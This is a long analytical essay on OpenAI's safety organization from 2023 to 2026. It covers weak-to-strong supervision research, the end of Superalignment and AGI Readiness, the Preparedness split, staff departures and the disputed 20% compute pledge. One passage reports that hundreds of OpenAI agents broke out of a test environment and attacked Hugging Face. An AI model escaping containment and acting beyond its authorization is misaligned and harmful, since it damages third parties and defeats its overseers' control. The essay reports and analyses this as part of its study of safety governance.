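Theorists have since tried to explain when the effect should occur. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the strong model's errors and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. The weak supervisor has to be fairly good, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Training also has to stop before the strong model learns the supervisor's errors, a problem that Burns and colleagues had seen in their own data. For one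 class of problems, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model will outperform its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. This is encouraging for the method of letting a model disagree with its labels, but the need for a good supervisor is a concern because human supervision will get worse relative to the task as the systems improve.

Other researchers have used the idea for a more ordinary purpose, training models when good labels are scarce. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two mechanisms behind it: the model corrects errors in the labels it receives, and it extends what it has learned to kinds of examples that the labels didn't cover. Burns and colleagues had expected such uses, since a way to align GPT-4 with only weak supervision would also make current models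 easier to train. So at least some long-horizon work can benefit current products, which makes it a little harder to argue that a company focused on products had nothing to gain from the team.

The same month the paper came out, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, set up Superalignment Fast Grants, which offered $10 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers to work on the problem. Because the money was for work outside the company, it is poor evidence of how OpenAI treated its own team.

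### From Altman's firing to the resignations

The paper came out a few weeks after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, then a director, gave Altman the news. In May 2026 he told the court that he had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, who he said also pitted executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). After the firing, he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Helen Toner, another director at the time, said Altman lacked candor and resisted the board's oversight. These complaints were about how Altman treated colleagues and directors, not about the Superalignment team, though they may have affected safety work.

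Sutskever lost his board seat. According to some press reports, he co-led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. He remained chief scientist until May 2024, and Leike ran the team for that half year without the more powerful of its two leaders.

The team also lost William Saunders, who resigned in February, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired in April for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus*. By mid-May, four of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left the company, including both of the team's leaders.

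On Monday, 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Sutskever and Leike resigned the next day. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and praised Altman and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leike wrote only "I resigned." On Friday he published his reasons, and news broke that OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members.

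Press accounts differ by a few days on when Leike and Sutskever resigned. Fortune (2024) and Quartz put both resignations on Tuesday, while Kahn dated Leike's to Friday and Sutskever's to two days earlier. Editor & Publisher gave Thursday as Leike's last day. Leike wrote on Friday that the day before had been his last, which settles most of this. Kahn probably mistook the day Leike explained his resignation for the day he resigned. Accounts also differ on the remaining staff. Cyprus Mail (2024), relaying a CNBC report, said that OpenAI reassigned "some" members, whereas Kahn wrote as if all who remained would move.

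### Leike's charges and the reply

Leike's complaint covered much more than his own team. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. His most quoted line was that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, confidentiality and effects on society as well as alignment, and he didn't think it was on course to get these things right.

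Leike described his team's trouble more mildly than many later accounts did. He wrote that over the past few months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. He didn't mention the pledge of 20% of secured compute or accuse anyone of breaking it. That accusation comes from Kahn's anonymous sources, and Leike's posts don't separately confirm it, though they do confirm that the team was sometimes short of computing power.

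Altman replied the same day, agreeing with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a longer answer on Saturday, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). An online forum reposted it in full as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They pointed to OpenAI's early calls for international governance of AGI, its work on making GPT-4 safe to release, and its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing new models for catastrophic risks. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf in the world, and said that releasing them safely would take an enormous amount of foundational work. They argued that the company needs "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities" because nobody can imagine every scenario in advance. They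 said they were willing to delay releases if the company hadn't yet met its safety bar.

Kahn read this as a move towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. That fairly describes the emphasis, but the reply also included a promise of research on "different timescales" and listed scalable oversight, one of the team's own subjects, among the hard problems. The contrast between testing and theory also doesn't describe the team very well. Its main paper consisted of experiments on existing models, and according to the team's founding announcement, researchers could study many of these problems on existing systems.

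Altman and Brockman argued for a general approach that few safety researchers would object to. They didn't dispute any of Leike's specific claims, give a figure for the compute that safety research received, or explain why a tight feedback loop required disbanding the team.

### The case for folding the team into research

Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts thought isolating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, in part because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. The reasoning was the same at Microsoft and Meta, except that the concern there was separation from product engineers rather than from the people who train the next model.

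The weak-to-strong paper gives this argument only limited support. The experiment relied on OpenAI's best models and its private ChatGPT preference data, so the researchers clearly needed close ties with the rest of the company. But they had access to both while they were a separate team.

Integration would have been an improvement only if the reassigned researchers kept working on their old subject, even though the groups they joined had nearer deadlines. Someone senior in the research division would also have had to get them chips without a promised share of computing power to point to, and the people training new models would have had to act on the researchers' findings. Holmes thought critics had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to concentrate more power under Altman.

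Four days after the team's end became public, OpenAI published a description of its safety work that didn't specify where the team's work had gone. OpenAI (2024) said that safety work had always happened across the company, that it covered both today's models and far more capable future ones, and that investment in it would only increase. It listed ten practices, including red teaming, child protection, election integrity and monitoring for abuse. The item on alignment research described "practical alignment" and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. None of the ten mentioned supervising superhuman systems. The document was short and written for a government summit in Seoul, so it didn't need to list everything the company does, but OpenAI could easily have included this information.

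Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams for "tighter connections". This repeated the earlier argument for integration, again without staff numbers or a research agenda. Since OpenAI had by then moved people around twice, outsiders would have had trouble following the old team's projects even if all of them had survived.

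### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after the team's end became public, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including Pachocki and John Schulman, the new head of alignment science. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

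Its composition was easy to criticize because Altman was helping to lead a review of decisions he was responsible for as chief executive, and the four directors made up half of the eight-member board that would receive their advice. Fortune (2024) noted that Leike's criticism could invite scrutiny of Altman's role.

In September Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chairman. He had joined the board in August, when OpenAI (2024) described his research on AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's powers would grow from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. OpenAI's own description was slightly narrower,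 giving the committee oversight of launches "along with the full board". In a February 2025 paper for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee as having the authority to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

Removing Altman from the committee addressed the most obvious objection. OpenAI called the new committee independent, but all four members sit on OpenAI's board, so they are independent only of the company's managers.

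Even a very strict committee of this kind would not replace the Superalignment team, though. It reviews models close to release and can hold them back, but it doesn't do research, and OpenAI's description doesn't give it a say over how much compute goes to problems that are years from being solved. A delayed launch might give safety staff more time to test that model, but this is different from learning how to supervise models built much later.

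### Was it the sponsor or the products?

Sutskever's absence explains a good deal about the team's last six months, when Leike and most of Kahn's sources described trouble with compute. No one has reported that OpenAI named another senior executive to lead the team with Leike. Sutskever testified that the team was doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a news report on the trial. As the team's former leader he would be expected to think so, but his remark suggests how much the team lost when the chief scientist was no longer there to argue for it.

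The crisis explains the dissolution itself less well, because Pachocki and Schulman could have taken over from Sutskever and Leike. Leike also wrote that safety culture had been losing ground for "years", so in his view the decline began well before Sutskever fell out with Altman. The crisis probably made an existing weakness worse.

The evidence that competition from products led to the breakup is also mixed. If managers had been moving people to more profitable work, the team should have shrunk before it ended. But Leike had put its size at about 20 in an interview some six months earlier, according to thezvi, and about 25 people remained in May after the departures. These rough figures give no sign that OpenAI was moving staff off the team. The launch of GPT-4o the day before the resignations is also weak evidence, since Leike described a long-running disagreement.

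Kahn's sources said who turned down the team's requests for GPUs, but not who got the GPUs instead, so the refusals don't show that the team lost out to products. The GPUs may have gone to ChatGPT's users or to the researchers building OpenAI's next frontier model. OpenAI said on 28 May, when it announced the new committee, that it had recently begun training that model, and such training is among the largest uses of chips an AI company has. If the GPUs went to the researchers, postponing every launch that spring would still have left the team short of compute.

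## OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and the reorganizations that followed

OpenAI's other long-horizon team, AGI Readiness, studied policy and told executives where it thought the company was unprepared. This work would have needed few GPUs, so a shortage of chips is very unlikely to have been the main reason OpenAI broke up the team in October 2024.

Miles Brundage had joined OpenAI about six years earlier as a research scientist on its policy team. He later became head of policy research and then senior advisor for AGI readiness. His groups led OpenAI's first system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and test results published with the model. They also published on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), regulation, and compute governance (using control over AI chips to influence who can build powerful systems).

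In his last job, Brundage worked on whether OpenAI could responsibly handle increasingly powerful systems and whether the rest of the world could, including the governments regulating companies like OpenAI. He disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold, so his team was working on a scale of levels instead. Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, testified in 2026 that it was particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

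The team's work included studying how governments should restrain OpenAI. Brundage described his role as advising the company's executives and board, and he didn't mention any power to stop a launch.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. He gave several related reasons and said it was hard to rank them. He had no time for research he considered important, and he thought some of it would have more impact outside the industry. OpenAI's prominence and the number of people reviewing its publications also made it hard for him to publish on every topic he cared about. He wanted to be less biased, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone whose employer stood to gain. He had also already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

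Fortune (2024) summarized Brundage's second complaint as OpenAI increasingly restricting what he could say in published research. His own wording was milder. He wrote that he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI on publication review, but that some limits were reasonable in a company and that he had helped write several versions of the policy. Still, the constraints had "become too much" for him. That could mean the rules had tightened, or that he now wanted to write about subjects on which any large AI company would be cautious.

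Brundage's most quoted statement was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most advanced models. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this assessment controversial. But he also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. A company can be unprepared for a system that nobody has built yet and still be preparing at a sensible pace.

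Brundage wrote that whether OpenAI was on track to be ready for AGI depended on its safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. If he was right about the leaders' views, they ended the team that was supposed to tell them what was missing even though they agreed that the company wasn't ready.

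Some readers thought Brundage was holding back. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist working on a book about the AI race, connected his exit to reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company to keep the money it had just raised. Brundage had written that he was initially worried when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, but that the steps taken to protect the mission had reassured him. The newsletter also relayed an online comment that if he had nothing more to tell executives, he had probably concluded that they weren't listening, and suggested that he might have kept his criticism mild so that safety-minded people would continue to join OpenAI.

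These readings are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly timing and tone. The last is especially hard to test because any polite farewell would fit it. Brundage's message to his colleagues, reproduced in the newsletter, points the other way. He told them that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, and that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. He probably would not have encouraged them to speak up if he thought it was useless, though he may have thought that too few of them did.

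OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new nonprofit with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. The offer makes it harder to argue that OpenAI wanted to silence this kind of research. But a nonprofit doesn't take part in the company's internal discussions, and Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems.

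In his post, Brundage explained his departure at length but didn't say why the team was ending or why OpenAI hadn't appointed another leader. The economists, previously led by Pamela Mishkin, were joining Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the others were joining various teams. Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. He didn't say how many people or projects were moving.

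### Campbell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

According to The Mendocino Voice, OpenAI gave team members a chance to look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell, one of the members, saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. Her account weakens the claim that OpenAI merely redistributed the team.

Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, quoted her as saying that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people often talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became more like a "product-focused organization". She said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without the kind of work the dissolved teams had done.

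Campbell's example was that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't claim that the model was dangerous. She argued that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, because a habit of skipping reviews would matter more with stronger models. Since Microsoft released the model, the incident shows a failure of the review process between the two partners more clearly than a decision by OpenAI to put sales first. The incident also probably happened too early to show a decline after the teams ended, since GPT-4 became public in March 2023.

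Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a great deal of money. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also accepted that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The answers are consistent if the mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, which doesn't strictly require OpenAI to build it. She also said that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organization she had joined.

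OpenAI's defence depended on treating the two goals as inseparable. Sam Altman testified a few days later that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI, Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. If he is right, commercial products pay for safety research as well as compete with it. Campbell's concession that the money was probably necessary supports the first half of that argument, but it doesn't show how much of the money went to safety.

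Her evidence has some weaknesses. Musk's side called her, and she had lost a team she valued. The Mendocino Voice also reported that she said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband Superalignment too, although that team had been gone since May. Either she or the reporter probably compressed the events. Her general description of how the company changed is more reliable than her dates, because Jan Leike and others who left at different times described something similar.

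Campbell also worried that the directors who replaced those who resigned in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. This probably doesn't conflict with Brundage's post, which he wrote nearly a year later, after OpenAI had added Zico Kolter, a specialist in AI safety, to the board.

Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, also made a more serious allegation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But as an expert witness, Schizer was assuming the facts a lawyer gave him, so his testimony is not evidence that the release happened as Molo described.

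The jury could have believed everything Campbell said and still rejected Musk's suit, so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI neglected safety, whether it should have kept AGI Readiness, or whether she described the company fairly.

### Mission Alignment, 2024 to 2026

Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, four weeks before Brundage resigned and on the same day that chief technology officer Mira Murati and two leading researchers said they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission. The reporter disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but nobody has disputed the facts he reported.

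Despite its name, the team was closer to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment. Nothing in its known description involves experiments on how to control advanced models, though Gizmodo guessed that it was Superalignment's successor. It did inherit some of Brundage's projects.

By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded this team as well and moved its seven members elsewhere. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" but resigned in early July.

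The projects that Brundage handed over lost their new team after about sixteen months, and then lost the person who had taken them on. Some may have continued in other teams, as embedding is supposed to allow, but no one has reported where they ended up. Each move makes an unfinished study less likely to survive, even if every manager supports it, because the new team has its own deadlines and did not choose the project.

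Competition for staff is unlikely to explain the end of Mission Alignment. The team had seven people, while OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by the time Brundage left. Managers could have kept the team with almost no effect on staffing elsewhere, so the decision suggests that they saw little benefit in a separate team for the mission.

### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

Much larger changes followed in the summer. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving OpenAI after a reorganization. He had joined the company in 2021, and his work included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Chief research officer Mark Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety.

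Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* presented this as replacing the head of safety with an executive in charge of both fields, but OpenAI kept a separate safety post one level down. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent successor.

Chen wrote in his memo that the demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models at a "much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shortened greatly. He argued that safety staff had to be close enough to research to keep up with it. Altman and Brockman had argued for integration in 2024 on different grounds, stressing that nobody can foresee every risk in advance.

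It is sensible to put safety testers near the people training a model if the model changes every few weeks, because a separate team would always be testing an old version. But this argument takes the schedule as given. Someone who thinks OpenAI releases models too quickly would want the safety staff to be able to slow them down, which is harder when their boss is also responsible for research.

The merger put OpenAI's safety teams under Glaese, a research lead who was also head of alignment and specialized in making models behave as intended. Headlines presented it as research absorbing safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. The merger might have given safety more influence over research decisions, or it might have left safety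 with one fewer senior person to speak for it. The reporting lines alone don't show which happened.

A later episode shows how hard it is to hold both jobs. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the inquiry's scope caused friction inside the company. OpenAI told the Journal that Glaese wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR, said he had warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. In the end, METR conducted a limited inquiry.

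The merger is not solely responsible for this, since any head of safety would have had to protect the company's secrets. But the same executive now has to weigh the value of outside scrutiny against the secrecy of the research she manages.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI created in 2023, is the hardest to classify. It evaluated whether the company's most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain the danger. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biological threats and models' ability to act more autonomously. Because the team studied models that existed or soon would, its work was closer to product work than that of Superalignment or AGI Readiness, even though the harms it considered were extreme.

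The Preparedness team had already gone through several changes. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, led it until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. The Obsolete Newsletter wrote, without giving details, that OpenAI moved his safety responsibilities to another team and effectively gave them less priority. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

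In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro would stay and focus on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (Adnkronos). The reported reason for the closure was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*). OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering.

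OpenAI contradicted the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who admitted she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which updated its story (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

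The Financial Times and OpenAI describe much the same arrangement, with different people leading different subjects, but disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. If a team ends when it stops being a unit with its own leader and budget, OpenAI's statement doesn't help its case much, because it lists three leaders and names no head of Preparedness. Jain, their common boss, doesn't fill that role because she is responsible for safety as a whole. But OpenAI may still run the three groups as one program with a shared budget and regular meetings, which outsiders couldn't see. The fairest description is that OpenAI split the team's leadership and kept its work, at least for the time being.

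The split could matter even if every test continues. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents both broke into computer systems and acted without authorization. A cybersecurity specialist might concentrate on the first problem and an autonomy specialist on the second. After July, the job of considering what happens when one model has both abilities seems to have fallen to Jain, in addition to her other responsibilities.

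OpenAI's later conduct somewhat supports its denial. In September 2026 it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and one it had never given a model before. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), the company said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

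OpenAI would hardly have given its flagship model an alarming rating if it had given up on this work. Some of the testing may have taken place before the split, so the rating isn't a clean test of the new structure. But it does show that OpenAI kept using the framework after dividing the team responsible for it, and the result caused the company some delay.

### Dissent in the autumn

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards.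 He thought this approach guarantees occasional failures, which will get worse as models become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* also quoted the company as saying it was working more with outside evaluators. The delays to Astra are evidence for the first claim, but the Hugging Face attack supports Robinson's claim, because OpenAI strengthened its controls only after the agents had got out.

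Robinson described the problem as cultural and didn't ask OpenAI to restore any of its old teams. If he is right, the debate over team structure is partly a distraction. In a company confident that it can fix everything later, a separate safety unit would probably write good reports that few people acted on, much as happened to Microsoft's ethics team.

The other dispute was over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, that autumn. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company. They said they had been pushing for more cooperation between companies on safety and had warned about new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Outsiders can't judge the leak allegation.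 Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. If that's true, Brundage's 2024 advice that speaking up is less risky than people think has become harder to believe at OpenAI.

### Declining priority or ordinary reorganization?

OpenAI's team closures are weaker evidence that safety keeps losing out at the company when considered alongside everything else that changed there. Adnkronos saw a pattern in them, writing that the sequence could hardly be an organizational coincidence.

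In April 2026 Fidji Simo, the head of AGI deployment, took medical leave, and OpenAI divided her duties among other executives (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). By August the company had lost its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, who had held the post for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) treated the safety departures as part of a wider turnover that included the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who also left within a year. Because OpenAI lost its revenue chief as quickly as its head of ethics, the high rate of departures doesn't show that the company cares less about ethics.

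The best comparison is with OpenAI's standalone robotics team, which the company broke up in November 2026, dividing its staff between research and product groups, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. OpenAI did almost exactly the same with its safety teams, so it evidently also dissolves teams that don't work on risk. Altman had urged employees to drop "side quests" while the company moved computing resources around and prepared to sell shares.

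The reasons differ, though. OpenAI said it had found that its general models, including Astra, could handle robotics tasks without a separate organization. Ryan's report cites an Nvidia simulation study in which an agent based on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the leading specialized models. Whether or not that study influenced OpenAI, outsiders can check the claim. OpenAI has offered no comparable finding for AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, such as evidence that other teams were already answering the same questions.

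The robotics case is also less reassuring than it seems, because if OpenAI removes whatever it considers a side quest before selling shares, it matters which safety work it puts in that category. Preparedness kept leaders for each of its subjects, which OpenAI needs covered for every major launch. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, whose questions were not tied to launches, ended completely. With only a few teams, the pattern could be chance, but it is what we would expect if competition from products shaped these decisions.

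The number of reorganizations is weak evidence of anything, but which work survived them is somewhat better evidence. It suggests that between 2024 and the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave less priority to standing teams that thought about the longer term. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI gave less priority to testing for dangerous capabilities. Scandinaro's new assignment is an exception to the decline in longer-term work, since it concerns self-improving AI, but he is one person and OpenAI is also trying to build such systems.

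Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful to the economy. In October he announced his return, saying that AI progress had entered a different phase in which solving the safety challenges had to become a central priority. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he had asked Madry to join him in working on the pace and implications of that progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. Neither gave him a formal title, according to Infobae, and OpenAI published no separate announcement.

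Madry's assignment sounds much like half of Brundage's old job, which was to tell OpenAI's leadership whether the company was ready for what it was building. The chief scientist listens to Madry, and Altman publicly thanked him for accepting. AGI Readiness had a team and a list of projects, and it also examined whether the rest of the world was ready. No one at OpenAI has publicly taken over that second question.

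## How much computing power safety research received

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team needed few chips for its work, but its Superalignment team needed many because it trained and tested large models. OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share of its compute to Superalignment's area of research. None of the other teams was promised a specific amount, and neither Microsoft nor Meta seems to have disclosed how much compute its safety researchers use.

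Computing power is therefore the only resource for which outsiders can compare a promise with estimates of what researchers received. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's wording can be read in several ways, and the most generous reading implies four times as much computing power as the least generous.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Because of the words "to date", the promise covered only computing power that OpenAI already owned or had contracted for in July 2023, not what it would buy later.

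Many people missed that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The headline in the South China Morning Post had the project using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* included the qualifier, referring to "today's secured computing power". Even Leike left it out when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

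The wording also left the schedule open. One of Kahn's sources for his May 2024 Fortune report complained that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

People can reach such different answers because OpenAI's sentence fits two ordinary ways of thinking about compute. If compute means the machines in a data center, a fifth of them for four years is 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year. If it means a budget of rented GPU-hours, researchers can use their fifth only once, which comes to 5% of the budget a year when spread over four years.

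### How growth shrinks the promise

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a company buys more chips. To see how fast, suppose that OpenAI's total compute was C in the first year of the pledge and then grew 2.5-fold every year. The growth rate is illustrative, not an OpenAI figure.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
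| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.1C |
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.8C |
| 0.2C in all, spread evenly | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2C |
| 0.2C in all, mostly at the end (0.01C a year, then 0.17C) | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2C |
| Total company compute (assumed) | C | 2.5C | 6.25C | 15.6C | 25.4C |

Each percentage is a share of the company's total compute in that year. Many readers in 2023 understood the promise as the top row describes it, but the words "to date" rule that out. Under every other reading, the promised compute falls to about 1% of the total or less by the fourth year, even if OpenAI delivers all of it.

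Secured compute includes capacity that a company has ordered but not yet received, so some of C in the example may not have been running in July 2023. If much of it was due to arrive in 2024 or 2025, OpenAI could have delivered a fifth of C on schedule and still given researchers very little in the first year.

Researchers who are promised a fixed amount of computing power don't lose any chips when the company grows, but they do fall behind. The team wanted to learn how to supervise the most capable models, and experiments on those models need more computing power with each generation.

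Even the smaller interpretations of the promise amount to a lot of money. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (2026), in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Spread evenly over four years, that is over $250 million a year, or about $10 million a year for each of the roughly 25 people on the team at the end. An executive could reasonably have doubted that so few people needed that much.

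In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's purchase commitments since the pledge at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services. The promised billion dollars is less than a tenth of one percent of that. Most of the spending comes after the pledge runs out in July 2027, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its word, but it does show how little the pledge could protect safety research in a company growing at that rate.

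### What Fortune's sources described

According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra compute, which people at OpenAI called flex compute. The sources said that Superalignment got far less than promised in the regular budget and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, gave the team these refusals. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

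One source said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Leike complained publicly that the team sometimes struggled for compute, which is consistent with this account but much less specific.

The sources all agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That would be a clear breach if the company owed the team 20% of that compute every year. If it owed 5% a year, a share well below 20% would be expected, so the sources' agreement is only weak evidence of a breach. Kahn's report has no figure for what the team received.

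It also gives no figures for how much the team requested or how often OpenAI turned down other teams. If OpenAI refused most of every team's flex requests in a year when GPUs were scarce, the refusals would reflect a shortage rather than a bias against safety. The budget is better evidence than the flex requests because executives had to decide in advance, every quarter, how much computing power the team's work deserved.

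Kahn's sources disagreed about how far the trouble predated the board crisis of November 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in April 2024, has since spoken on the record. According to the summary of his interview in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI made personnel changes and did some "reprioritization" after November, and it broke the 20% commitment. He had a grievance against the company, but the anonymous sources may have had one too, and unlike them he is publicly accountable for what he said.

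If the team's shortage of computing power began in November 2023, Sutskever's fall from power is enough to explain it. If it began in July, the company never gave the team what it had promised, even while Sutskever was there as chief scientist to demand it, and competition for chips is the better explanation.

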